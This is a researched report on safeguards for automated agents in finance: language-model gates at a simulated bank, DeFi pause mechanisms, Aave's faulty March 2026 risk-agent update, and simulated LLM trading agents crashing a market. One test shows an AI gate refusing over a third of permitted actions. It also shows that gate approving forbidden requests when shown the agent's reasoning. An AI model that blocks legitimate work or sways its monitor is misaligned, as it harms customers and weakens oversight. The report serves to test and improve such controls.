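| Check | Wrong decisions stopped, of 20 | Right decisions stopped, of 980 | Break-even ratio |
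|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates | 12 | 49 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.3 | 84 | 12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.3 | 144 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | 490 | 29 |

Llama's check catches the most errors but needs the highest ratio, because it stops half of the sound decisions. The rates could differ in a bank where only 2% of decisions are wrong, so the table is a rough guide.

The ratio also depends on how common errors are. At the assumed rates, it falls below two if 100 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong and rises to about 43 if only two are. It also rises if reviewers make mistakes. If they correct only nine of the 12 errors they see, an error must cost nearly seven times as much as a delay.

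A bank can apply the same calculation to individual payments. If a delay costs $50 and an error loses the whole payment, then at a ratio of five the bank saves money by stopping flagged payments above about $250 and letting smaller ones through. This assumes that large and small payments are equally likely to be wrong.

### Responses short of a halt

A cheaper response lowers the break-even point. The forecasting system in *FinAbstain* (2026), for example, predicts only when its uncertainty is low enough. Otherwise it gives no forecast, requests more evidence, reduces the amount at stake or refers the case to a person. The table shows the options for the first section's invented agent, which set a borrowing limit of $10 million on four runs and $13 million on the fifth.

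| Response | What happens to the borrowing limit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The agent runs several more times | Every run may have the same fault |
| Fixed rule | Software sets it at a quarter of trading volume | The rule ignores everything else the agent considers |
| Human review | An analyst decides | Reviewers are slow and can handle only so many cases |
| Delay | The new limit takes effect after a day unless someone cancels it | Somebody has to be watching |
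| Cap | It can rise by no more than 10% | Correct increases take longer too |
| Freeze | Nobody can take out new loans against the token | Every borrower is affected |

Retries can weaken a gate if the agent is allowed to keep trying until the gate approves. If a gate wrongly approves a bad request 10% of the time, three independent attempts give that request a 27% chance of being approved at least once. A safer rule is to fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them.

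A cap also limits the damage from errors that the check misses. On a blockchain, designers can build a cap into a contract as a rate limit, which restricts how much a value can change, or how much money can leave, in a given period. If a $10 million borrowing limit can rise by at most 20% a day, a faulty agent needs four days to double it, which gives the operators that long to notice.

The rate limit can apply in only one direction. A limit on increases, for example, would not have blocked the correction from $10 million to $5 million in the first section. But whether an increase or a decrease is safer depends on which value is changing. Lowering a borrowing limit stops new loans, while lowering a collateral price can trigger liquidations. A faulty limit can also cause harm, as Aave's price limit did in March 2026.

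Some contracts delay price updates instead. The contract waits, say, an hour before using a new price from the oracle, so that someone can block a false one. But this also means the contract uses old prices when the market really is falling. Suppose a token drops from $200 to $150 within that hour. Ten tokens are now worth $1,500, but the contract still values them at $2,000. With a maximum loan-to-value ratio of 86%, a user can borrow $1,720 against them and never repay.

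A timelock delays changes to a contract's rules. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) points out that the delay gives people time to detect an unsafe change, but that somebody must also have the authority to stop it.

### Pausing a smart contract

A pause is usually a stored on/off setting that the contract checks before it runs a function. Chainlink's *PausePolicy* rejects every transaction it covers while the setting is on. The *Emergency Pause* at Maple, a lending protocol, is more selective. Authorised officials can pause the whole protocol or one contract, and can exempt a named function so they can still make repairs.

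Aave's documentation, *Frozen Markets and Reserves*, distinguishes between freezing and pausing a reserve, which is the pool for one token.

| Action | Frozen reserve | Paused reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit or borrow | No | No |
| Repay | Yes | No |
| Withdraw | Yes | No |
| Liquidate a loan | Yes | No |

Aave's voters, or administrators they appoint, can freeze and unfreeze a reserve. An emergency administrator can also pause one. *Axient* (2026) instead proposes a design in which a guardian can immediately block every action that increases risk, while recovery follows a slower, governed process.

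The speed of a pause depends on who has to agree. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examined 52 emergency interventions, nearly all after 2020. Fixed groups of key holders typically contained an incident in about 30 minutes, appointed councils took 60–90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks. Councils succeeded more often than key holders (54% compared with 38%), but they handled only nine cases, which may have been easier. Narrow interventions, such as freezing one account or function, worked at least as well as broad ones. If that holds generally, there is little reason to stop a whole protocol when the fault affects one token.

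The power to pause can also expire. Balancer, an exchange protocol, allowed its team to pause some pools only for a fixed period. When an attacker exploited a flaw in November 2025, the team paused the newer pools but could not pause those whose period had ended.

Even 30 minutes is too slow for attacks that finish within a single transaction. Elem and Talmon describe a newer kind of gate for these attacks. A protocol's developers list conditions that must never occur, such as a healthy loan becoming open to liquidation in one transaction. The computer that orders the network's transactions simulates each one first and drops any that would cause a listed condition, so the gate stops only what the developers thought to forbid.

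### Borrowers who cannot repay

In November 2023, Aave paused the second version of its Ethereum protocol because of a security flaw. The pause kept attackers out, but it also stopped borrowers from repaying or adding collateral. Gauntlet's *Aave v2/v3 Security Incident Risk Analysis* (2023) simulated how much bad debt, the part of the loans that the collateral could no longer cover, might result if prices moved during the pause. Bad debt exceeded the amounts in the table in only 5% of the simulations.

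| Length of pause | Price volatility | Loans open to liquidation | Bad debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | As in the past year | $32 million | $5,000 |
| One week | Twice as high | $35 million | $180,000 |
| Two weeks | As in the past year | $35 million | $240,000 |
| Two weeks | Twice as high | $37 million | $700,000 |

The protocol stood to lose little, but borrowers with tens of millions of dollars in loans could have faced liquidation as soon as the pause ended, with no chance to prevent it.

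Aave therefore planned a grace period for the restart on 13 November. For about three hours, users with loans or collateral in WETH, a token version of ether, could repay or add collateral without being liquidated. Gauntlet and Chaos Labs, another risk adviser, supported this length in their *Grace Sentinel Recommendations* (2023). By then, only about $60,000 of loans had become eligible for liquidation. Gauntlet also set conditions for skipping the grace period, such as unusually volatile prices combined with many loans close to insolvency, because further delay could then cause lenders losses. Aave later built the mechanism into its third version, according to BGD's *Aave v3.1 and Aave Origin*.

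A freeze that allows repayment can still leave people stuck. On 18 April 2026, an attacker obtained a large amount of the token rsETH through a flaw in another company's system. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* states that the attacker used $221 million of it as collateral on Aave and borrowed about $193 million. Aave's emergency council began freezing the token 77 minutes after the theft, according to the times in that report and in the forum notice *rsETH incident* (2026). The freeze stopped new loans against rsETH but could not reverse the loans the attacker had already taken.

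Two days later, the council also froze WETH in six markets. The freeze still allowed withdrawals, but users had already borrowed almost all the WETH in the main pools, so little was left to withdraw. Liquidators who seized WETH collateral could receive only a claim on the pool, and Aave warned that this would slow liquidations. The main cause of these problems was the lack of WETH in the pools rather than the freeze. Operators therefore need to check whether users can carry out the actions a response still allows before choosing it.

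### Two gates at a simulated bank

A gate can prevent useful work too. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian tested the DeepSeek and Jev gates on customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. He added the gates to structural checks, which examine a proposal's form, such as whether its arguments are valid, and compared this setup with the structural checks alone.

Each arrangement handled 90 tasks three times, for 270 runs. A DeepSeek model played the bank's agent and another language model played the customer. No person reviewed the agent's proposed changes, so "review" and "block" both resulted in refusal. The agent could then make two more proposals, and a third refusal ended the run.

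| Result | Structural checks only | DeepSeek gate | Jev gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 121 | 81 | 70 |
| Task failed | 139 | 182 | 193 |
| Outcome unknown | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Run ended by a third refusal | – | 71 | 108 |
| Size limit caused all three refusals | – | 67 | 57 |
| Gate's own decisions caused all three | – | 1 | 41 |

The order would stay the same however the unknown runs had turned out. But the lower completion rates do not show whether the gates made the bank safer, because the benchmark scored only whether the agent completed the task. A refused change might have been harmful or what the customer needed, and nobody had determined which changes the bank's policy permitted.

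The software refused many changes without sending them to the gate, because the input, including the policy and the conversation, was longer than 90,000 bytes. It automatically marked these cases for review, which meant a refusal. This happened to 259 of the 916 changes proposed with the DeepSeek gate and 222 of the 864 proposed with the Jev gate. Retrying was unlikely to help because the conversation did not get any shorter.

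The DeepSeek gate completed 40 fewer tasks than the structural checks, and the size limit ended 67 of its runs. The limit could account for the whole difference, but nobody knows how many of those runs would otherwise have succeeded. The software also rejected three of Jev's answers under a formatting rule because their probabilities added up to 0.99 instead of 1.

A bank that tests a gate should count how many proposals reach it. At least 98% of the answers the two gates returned were valid, but only 70% of all proposals got a valid decision from the DeepSeek gate, and 74% from the Jev gate.

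### A gate that repeated its mistakes

To find out which gate followed the rules better, Khatchadourian wrote 108 cases with known answers, covering six kinds of rule, such as identity checks and expiry dates. Each scenario had three versions, in which the action was permitted, forbidden or impossible to judge because evidence was missing. In one scenario, a referral offer ended on 15 September 2025. The right answer was "allow" if the date was 13 September, "block" if it was 17 September and "review" if the date was unavailable. Each gate judged every case three times.

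| Measure | DeepSeek gate | Jev gate |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement among three runs | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Decisions that matched the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Cases with the same wrong answer every time | 9 | 46 |
| Permitted actions allowed | 106 of 106 | 67 of 107 |
| Forbidden actions allowed | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |
| Actions allowed despite missing evidence | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |

The Jev gate gave the same answer across runs more often than the other gate, but it was less likely to follow the rules. A bank that chose between the gates by their consistency would have picked the worse one. Rerunning the Jev gate and stopping the transaction when the runs disagreed would have caught few of its errors, since it made most of them on all three runs.

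Some of these errors would not have affected the bank, because "block" and "review" both refuse the action. If the two count as the same answer, the DeepSeek gate was right on 97.5% of decisions and the Jev gate on 76.3%. The Jev gate still refused more than a third of permitted actions and allowed a third of actions with missing evidence. It refused every forbidden action, so a test of only forbidden actions would not have revealed these errors.

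Another test suggests that a gate may rely on the agent's explanation. Khatchadourian tested two related situations from one referral task, varying the date and whether the gate received the agent's reasoning. After the offer expired, the Jev gate still allowed 18 of 20 requests when it received the reasoning, but only one of 20 when it did not. The DeepSeek gate blocked all 40. The cause is uncertain because this is a single task and removing the reasoning also shortened the input. A bank can easily run the same comparison on its own gate.

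Khatchadourian used an ordinary program, not a language model, to work out the right answers for the 108 cases from the date, the customer's details and the written rule. Where a bank can state a rule this precisely, it can let such a program decide and use the language-model gate only for cases that need judgment.

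## What happened when Aave's automated risk agent set an inconsistent price limit?

An ordinary rule-based program can also do harm if nobody compares its output with the market. On 10 March 2026, an automated risk agent at Aave changed a price limit, which caused the protocol to undervalue one type of collateral by about 2.85%. Within two minutes, liquidators had repaid $26.6 million of borrowers' debt and taken $27.6 million of collateral in return. None of those loans could have been liquidated before the change.

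The agent was a program built on fixed formulas and a lookup of past exchange rates, not a language model. Chaos Labs, the risk adviser that ran it, had set out its rules in *Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* (2025). Rerunning the agent on the same data should give the same faulty update, so a replay would not have revealed the problem.

### How the price cap works

The collateral was wstETH, a token that represents staked ether, which is locked up to help run the Ethereum network in return for rewards. As the rewards build up, each wstETH becomes worth more ether. Aave values the token by multiplying its exchange rate with ether by the price of ether. An attacker who inflated the exchange rate could borrow more than the collateral was worth and never repay.

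Aave therefore caps the rate. The cap starts from a reference rate, recorded at a reference time, and rises steadily from there:

cap = reference rate × (1 + yearly growth limit × days since the reference time / 365)

Aave uses the live exchange rate or the cap, whichever is lower. For wstETH, the cap allowed yearly growth of 9.68%, while Chaos Labs' example put the token's real growth at 3.1%. The cap therefore rises further above the market rate unless somebody updates the reference rate. The reference rate for wstETH was still 1.1572, which dated from February 2024 according to *Aave*, an article on Rekt, a site that covers crypto losses. By March 2026, the formula gave a cap of about 1.39, some 13% above the market. This didn't harm borrowers, but it would have let an attacker push the exchange rate well above the market before the cap took effect.

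In July 2025, Chaos Labs proposed that an agent refresh the figures automatically. LlamaRisk, Aave's other risk adviser, supported the plan but warned that too low a growth limit would undervalue collateral. The failure in March came from a different setting.

### The update of 10 March

LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) reports that the agent's authority took effect on the morning of 10 March, about two hours before its first update. Chaos Labs' software calculated the new figures outside the blockchain and then published them on it. Aave's contracts checked the figures against preset limits, and an automated Chainlink service triggered the change. Rekt reports that the update took effect one block (about 12 seconds on Ethereum) after publication and that nobody reviewed it.

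The agent used the exchange rate from seven days earlier as its target. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) puts this at about 1.2282, which was 6.1% above the stored rate. As a precaution against a faulty or hijacked agent, however, the contract allowed the reference rate to rise by only 3% every three days:

1.1572 × 1.03 = 1.1919

The agent submitted 1.1919, the highest value allowed. It nevertheless set the reference time to 3 March, as if it had reached its target.

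| | Intended | Actually set |
|---|---|---|
| Reference rate | 1.2282 | 1.1919 |
| Reference time | 3 March | 3 March |
| Permitted growth since then | about 0.002 | about 0.002 |
| Cap | about 1.230 | about 1.194 |
| Live exchange rate | about 1.229 | about 1.229 |

The real exchange rate had passed 1.19 in January 2025, so the token had been growing from that level for more than a year, but the cap allowed for only one week of growth.

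Aave's contracts accepted the update because each figure was within its own limit. *Risk Agents maintenance proposal*, which activated the agent, lists a maximum change for the reference rate and another for the growth limit. Neither applies to the cap calculated from these figures together. The reference rate rose by 3%, while the cap fell by about 14%, from 1.39 to 1.194.

### Forty-seven liquidations in two minutes

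Aave's reported price for wstETH dropped from $2,534.76 to $2,462.77 from one block to the next, while the price of ether stayed the same. A fall of this size would not threaten most loans, but the affected borrowers had used wstETH as collateral for loans of WETH. Because the two usually rise and fall together, Aave's E-Mode lets such borrowers take larger loans, and many had borrowed close to the limit.

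Suppose a borrower has 100 wstETH, and Aave permits debt of up to 95% of the collateral's value. At the true exchange rate, the collateral is worth 122.9 WETH and supports up to 116.7 WETH of debt, so a loan of 115 WETH is safe. At the capped rate, the collateral supports only 113.4 WETH of debt, so anyone may liquidate the loan.

| Time on 10 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:46 | The update takes effect, and the first liquidations follow in the same block |
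| 11:48 | The last of 47 liquidations |
| 13:13 | Chaos Labs confirms that it has paused all updates from its risk agents |
| 14:11 | Chaos Labs reports that it has found the cause |
| 15:53 | Aave's price for wstETH is correct again |

Liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. LlamaRisk says it noticed the unusual liquidations within minutes, but by then even an immediate pause would have come too late. The pause at 13:13 stopped further updates but did not correct the price, which stayed wrong for more than four hours.

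Operators also cut the limit on new loans of wstETH to a single token in each of the two affected markets, Core and Prime. While Aave undervalued wstETH, people could have borrowed it against too little collateral.

### Losses and refunds

Borrowers lost money in two ways. They paid the usual 1% liquidation bonus on loans that should not have been liquidated. Because Aave undervalued their wstETH, liquidators also received more of it for each unit of debt they repaid. A liquidator who repaid 100 WETH received wstETH worth about 104 WETH. LlamaRisk put the bonuses at $267,000 and the extra collateral at $761,000, for a total of about $1.03 million.

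Chaos Labs stressed that the protocol had no bad debt. Bad debt is a poor measure of how serious this failure was, because undervaluing collateral harms borrowers rather than lenders. One forum member made a similar point in reply to the post-mortem.

The next day, TokenLogic's *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) proposed setting aside about 513 ETH from Aave's treasury to refund the borrowers in full. Recoveries reduced the expected cost to the treasury to about 317 ETH. The largest recovery, 141.6 ETH, came from money that a trader had paid to place liquidations immediately after the update. Aave also contributed 13.3 ETH of its liquidation fees, and BGD Labs, the developer that had designed the price cap, negotiated the return of 41.6 ETH from another trader. One forum member supported the refund but wanted the company responsible for the error to repay the treasury.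 Otherwise, he argued, Aave's contractors would have no financial reason to test their systems more carefully.

### Checks that would have stopped the update

The simplest check requires the new cap to be above the live exchange rate. A cap of 1.194 clearly fails against a live rate of 1.229, and both figures were available before the update took effect. Any required margin above the live rate would have to be small, because even the intended cap was only about 0.1% above the market.

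LlamaRisk's response to the *Post-Mortem* (2026) recommends this comparison or a pre-execution simulation. To simulate an update, the operator copies the blockchain's current state to a private machine, runs the update there and examines the result. A simulation on 10 March would have shown the cap overriding the live rate. The operator could also have counted how many loans the update would expose to liquidation.

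Chaos Labs already ran simulations before its updates, but it explained in a reply under its *Post-Mortem* that these tests did not normally cover a reference rate as old as this one. A copy of the live blockchain would have contained the old rate even if no one had thought to test for it.

Aave could also require the reference rate and time to move together. Under the version Chaos Labs promised, an agent that cannot reach its target rate in one step chooses an earlier reference time that produces the intended cap. The formula needs roughly four months of permitted growth to get from 1.1919 to a cap of about 1.230, so the agent would have set the reference time to November 2025 instead of 3 March.

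The price-cap contract has its own validation rules, which LlamaRisk (2026) listed in April. A new reference time must be later than the old one and no more than 180 days in the past, and a new reference rate cannot exceed the live rate. These rules help prevent a cap that is too high, but the faulty update satisfied all of them because its cap was too low.

Chaos Labs also promised to check, before publishing an update, that the cap would stay above the live rate plus some expected growth. People would take over when the agent needed too many steps to reach its target. The company was discussing further smart-contract safeguards with BGD Labs, but BGD Labs' engagement ended on 1 April, and Chaos Labs' risk agents published no updates after 8 April.

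### Was it a rare case?

Chaos Labs called the failure a narrow edge case. It said the price cap had worked for about two years without a false alarm. It also argued that, because the wstETH exchange rate normally moves by only 0.06–0.08% a week, the agent would never need to raise the reference rate by 6.1% at once if updates were regular. The company accepted responsibility for the update but denied that it revealed a flaw in the agent's basic design.

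LlamaRisk called the failure "deterministic and reproducible". The contract's 3% limit was fixed and known, and software bound by it should have accounted for it.

Both descriptions are accurate, but "rare" is misleading for an agent's first day. Aave introduced the agent because old reference rates had fallen behind the market, so it was bound to encounter such rates when it started. LlamaRisk's figures from late April show that at least seven of the other 13 assets the agent could update, including rETH, cbETH and sUSDe, also had lagging reference rates, with live rates still 5% to 7% above them. If the agent had applied the same method to these assets, combining a 3% increase with a week-old reference time, their caps would also have been below the market.

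Rekt also reports, citing another source, that the agent's software had calculated a similar mismatch about a month earlier, before it was connected to Aave's contracts. If so, a review of its trial output could have revealed the fault before anyone lost money.

Beyond a fix for this agent, LlamaRisk asked for the right to co-sign changes to risk settings, so that none could take effect without its approval, and for access to the agents' tests. It also proposed that, before Aave approves a new agent, someone should work out what would happen if the agent made the most extreme update its limits allow. For this agent, that update would have combined a 3% rise in the reference rate with a recent reference time, as happened on 10 March.

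LlamaRisk had a stake in the outcome because it was asking for more authority over a rival's work. But anyone can check the arithmetic, which supports LlamaRisk's view that a simple test would have caught the error.

### The dispute over a circuit breaker

A forum member suggested a circuit breaker that would detect an abnormal fall in the rate and pause liquidations. Chaos Labs replied that this could interfere with the cap's purpose. If an attacker inflated the live exchange rate from 1.23 to 1.40, for example, the cap should stay far below the live rate to block the false value. A breaker that treated this gap as a fault would pause liquidations during the attack.

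The objection is weaker if the breaker monitors the rate Aave actually uses. In the example, that rate would rise slightly until it reached the cap, so the breaker would not trip. On 10 March, by contrast, the rate Aave used fell 2.84% in a single block while the live rate barely changed.

Even this breaker could cause harm if stakers suffered a real loss. The exchange rate would then fall for a good reason, and pausing liquidations could leave lenders with bad loans. A check on the proposed cap avoids this problem because it runs only when somebody changes the settings. But it could wrongly block an update if operators tried to tighten a loose cap during an attack, since the new cap would be below the inflated live rate. A person would then need the authority to override the check.

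### The interest-rate agent in February

Two weeks before the failure, LlamaRisk had criticised another of Chaos Labs' automated agents, which adjusted interest rates. When borrowers have taken most of the deposits in one of Aave's pools, lenders may be unable to withdraw. To encourage repayment, Aave raises the borrowing rate steeply once borrowing passes a threshold, and a setting called slope2 determines how steeply. For WETH, slope2 had been fixed at 20%. Under the published plan, the agent would start slope2 at 8% and raise it while borrowing stayed above the threshold.

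LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026) compared this plan with the blockchain's records. On 6 February, borrowing passed the threshold of 92% of deposits. Six hours later, when borrowing had reached 95.4%, the agent cut slope2 from 8% to 6.5%. In mid-February, slope2 stayed below 8% for 125 consecutive hours. During that period, borrowing reached 99.85% of deposits, and the highest rate the formula could produce was 9.18%. That maximum would have been 10.45% with slope2 at 8%, and 22.45% at the old setting.

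Chaos Labs did not dispute the 6.5% figure. It replied in the same thread that 8% was a starting value rather than a fixed minimum. It said it had lowered the setting deliberately because staking returns had fallen, and a sharp rise in borrowing costs might have forced many borrowers who used staked ether as collateral to sell at once. It added that the pool had not incurred a deficit during the episode.

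This defence may justify the lower rate, but it is hard to reconcile with the published plan. According to LlamaRisk's quotations from the plan, software would always keep slope2 within predefined limits. Under a later post, slope2 was to start at its minimum in each market, and the recommended starting value for WETH was 8%. Outsiders could not tell whether the cut broke the limits because Chaos Labs did not publish the ones it was using. Comparing each update with the published minimum would have flagged the cut on 6 February, and Chaos Labs could have explained it at the time.

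### After Chaos Labs left

In early April, Chaos Labs announced that it was leaving because the engagement no longer reflected how it believed risk should be managed. Aave Labs, which develops the protocol, said in the thread *Chaos Labs Is Leaving Aave* that it had rejected several requests, including one to make Chaos Labs the only risk adviser.

LlamaRisk and Aave Labs then took over the account that can manually change Aave's risk settings, according to LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026). Both must sign every change made from this account. LlamaRisk recommends the settings, and Aave Labs reviews their technical safety. Chaos Labs and BGD Labs had shared the account under the same rule, but the automated agent could change settings without their signatures. LlamaRisk got the co-signing role it had asked for, but only for manual changes.

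When a forum member asked what would happen if the two signers disagreed, LlamaRisk explained each signer's role but did not name anyone who could decide between them. Without both signatures, the old setting stays in force, which can also be dangerous.

Old settings were already a problem in late April, when LlamaRisk found that the cap for sUSDe on Ethereum was 52% above the live rate and that some other reference rates were more than 800 days old. It proposed new reference rates for the worst cases, taking each rate and its timestamp from the same past reading of the contract so that they would match.

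The emergency limits on wstETH loans also stayed in place after the emergency ended. In June, LlamaRisk noted that both were still set at one token and recommended raising them to 7,000 in Core and 18,000 in Prime.

Aave is rebuilding the automated agents. In May, its voters supported renewing LlamaRisk's contract, which lists a new price-cap agent and circuit breakers among its planned work. But the first replacement is for Pendle's principal tokens, which pay a fixed amount on a set date. LlamaRisk's *Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE* describes software that signs each update and reads its settings from a public register on the blockchain, so outsiders can compare its behaviour with the published method. Aave's voters, rather than the risk adviser, control the smart contracts.

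The new agent also limits how far a single update can lower the price, but doesn't limit increases. LlamaRisk's tests used a maximum fall of 0.1 percentage points, with a waiting period between updates. A similar limit on wstETH would have given people time to notice the error before most of the damage occurred, but it would also have slowed the response to a real loss.

The new system reuses Aave's existing checks on the size and timing of updates. The faulty update in March passed checks of this kind, so a new price-cap agent would also need to compare the cap directly with the live rate. According to LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* (2026), by the end of August the agent for Pendle tokens was on Ethereum awaiting a vote to activate it, and LlamaRisk was still proposing changes to other risk settings through the manual process.

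## Do trading pauses help when many agents react alike?

The failure at Aave began with one faulty update, but a market can also fall because hundreds of agents each make a decision that passes every check. Suppose 400 investors each have an agent that manages 300 shares of the same company, and a false news story about the company appears. Each agent decides to sell all its shares. Rerunning the case or using a different model gives the same decision, so neither check reveals a problem. Yet the agents are about to sell 120,000 shares within a few minutes, and there may be too few buyers.

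A check for this problem has to cover the whole market. It can track the price, the balance of buy and sell orders, and how similarly the agents trade.

### Measuring whether agents trade alike

A common measure of similar trading, named after the economists Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, looks at the share of traders in a stock who are buying:

herding = |share of buyers in this stock − usual share of buyers| − average difference expected by chance

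Suppose agents usually buy in half of their trades, and 100 of them trade one stock in an hour. If 20 buy and 80 sell, the share buying differs from one half by 0.30. Among independent traders, that difference would average about 0.04. Subtracting this leaves a measure of 0.26. If the agents traded independently, the measure would average zero.

Strictly speaking, herding means ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. Agents can also sell together without watching each other, because they read the same news and interpret it the same way. The measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

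Nobody knows how high this measure would be for today's agents. Ren and colleagues found no study that applied it to live trading by agents, and a single firm can't calculate it for the whole market from its own records. The experiments they reviewed had mixed results. In tests at the Federal Reserve, language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one.

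### The US limit-up limit-down rule

The price is much easier to watch. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour, an event now called the flash crash. In response, US exchanges designed the limit-up limit-down (LULD) rule, a circuit breaker for individual stocks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, approved it as a trial in 2012 and permanently in 2019. The exchanges' website for the LULD Plan describes the steps:

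1. Software calculates a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the past five minutes. It updates the reference only after 30 seconds, and only if the new average is at least 1% away from the old reference.
2. The software sets a band above and below the reference, and exchanges must prevent trades outside it.
3. If the lowest offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest bid rises to the top, the stock enters a "limit state".
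4. Traders then have 15 seconds to fill or cancel all the orders at the limit. If they do, trading continues.
5. If they don't, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it may extend by another five minutes.

The band's width depends on the stock's tier and previous closing price. Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes and some heavily traded funds, and Tier 2 contains nearly all others. The current figures are from the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026).

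| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

The bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day, except for Tier 2 stocks above $3.

For example, a Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $25 has a price band from $23.75 to $26.25. At 11:00:00, a wave of sell orders pushes the lowest offer down to $23.75. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price by 11:00:15, trading continues. Otherwise, it stops until at least 11:05:15.

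A slower fall may not trigger the rule. If the same stock loses 25 cents a minute, the five-minute average falls too, so the price never gets more than about 4% below the reference. After ten minutes the stock has lost 10% of its value without a pause.

Most limit states don't lead to a trading pause. In 2025, there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 11% as many pauses as limit states. Pauses in large stocks are rare. The roughly 1,000 company stocks in Tier 1 together had about 0.4 pauses a day, out of 43 in the whole market.

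The protection will be weaker at night. Some exchanges are due to start overnight trading on 6 December 2026, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands of at least 20% for those hours, with no automatic pauses. The main exchange can still halt a stock, but the halt lasts for the rest of the night session.

### A false headline in a simulated market

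In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated many agents reading the same false headline. They first asked three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) what they would do with 300 shares in 108 market situations, three times each. Half of the situations included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. DeepSeek and Gemini would therefore have perfect decision agreement on these cases.

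Without the headline, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek often sold after a sharp fall if it was already losing money, while Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares.

The researchers then built a market in which one share is always worth $100. Value traders buy when the price is lower and sell when it is higher, at a rate of 80 shares per second for each dollar of difference. Every sale pushes the price down, and pushes it further when the market is volatile. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides every four minutes, which is about how long TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, took to decide in their tests. The agents start at different moments, so their orders arrive over four minutes.

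Each run simulates one hour. The headline appears after ten minutes and reaches about 93% of the agents. Wang and Saxena count a run as a flash crash if the price falls at least 5% below $100 at any moment. With DeepSeek agents, flash crashes occurred in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and all runs with 300 or more. The rates for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these.

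The next table shows how changes to the agents affected the crash rate. Most of the rates come from 30 runs, and some from 50. Except in the mixed market, all the agents used DeepSeek's decisions.

| Agents | Crashes with 200 agents | Crashes with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One decision every four minutes | 93% | 100% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 92% | 100% |
| Five investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
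| Headline reaches only half | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent has its own cycle, from one to ten minutes | 0% | 13% |

Mixing the models barely helped, because all three sell on this headline, much as models from different companies often share factual errors. Giving the agents cycles of different lengths helped far more, because it spread their orders over ten minutes and left the value traders time to buy. The 13% is four runs out of 30 (95% confidence interval about 5% to 30%). With 600 such agents, the market crashed in 97% of runs.

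Some of these crashes may have lasted only seconds. When 200 agents react, they sell about 56,000 shares in four minutes, or 233 per second. The value traders buy shares at that rate once the price is about $2.90 below $100, so steady selling would not cause a 5% fall. The deeper dips occur when several agents happen to sell their whole positions at nearly the same time. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents caused no crashes. Steady selling by 400 agents would push the price about 5.8% below $100, and splitting their orders did not prevent a crash in any run.

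### The pause rule in the simulation

The runs described so far had no pause rule. Wang and Saxena added one in separate runs. Trading paused for five minutes if the price stayed for 15 seconds at the limit of a 5% band around its average over the past five minutes. During a pause, the agents' orders waited in line.

After the false headline, the rule triggered no pauses in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. With DeepSeek agents, the market crashed in 92% of runs with 200 agents and all runs with 400, the same rates as without the rule. The researchers explain that the orders arrive over four minutes, so the average falls along with the price, as in the example of the slow fall. Many of the dips probably also ended before the price had spent 15 seconds at the limit.

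The simulated rule is simpler than the real one. As the paper describes it, the simulated band follows the five-minute average price, while the real rule's reference price moves only in steps of at least 1%. The real reference price therefore lags further behind a falling price, so the real rule might have started a pause in some of these runs.

The pause rule helped more when the initial shock came from outside the agents. In another test, an outside seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes. The price fell by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, which tend to sell after a fall. The pause rule took effect about twice per run and reduced the fall to 12.9%, removing about half of the extra fall that the agents had caused.

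### Stopping the agents instead of the market

Wang and Saxena also tested three controls on the agents themselves, all of which work without asking the language model:

- An order freeze stops the agents from placing new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. The trigger is three times the normal variation (standard deviation) of one-minute price changes.
- Hard limits cap each agent's position at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position.
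- A source check lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

The table gives the average of each run's largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Rule | False headline | Outside sale of 120,000 shares | Outside sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without any rule | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Pause rule | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
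| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The order freeze worked against all three shocks. It reacts to a fall within one minute, before a five-minute average has moved far. It also stops only the agents, so the value traders can keep buying, while a market-wide pause stops both buyers and sellers. The source check prevented the headline crash completely but could not help when the agents were reacting to prices.

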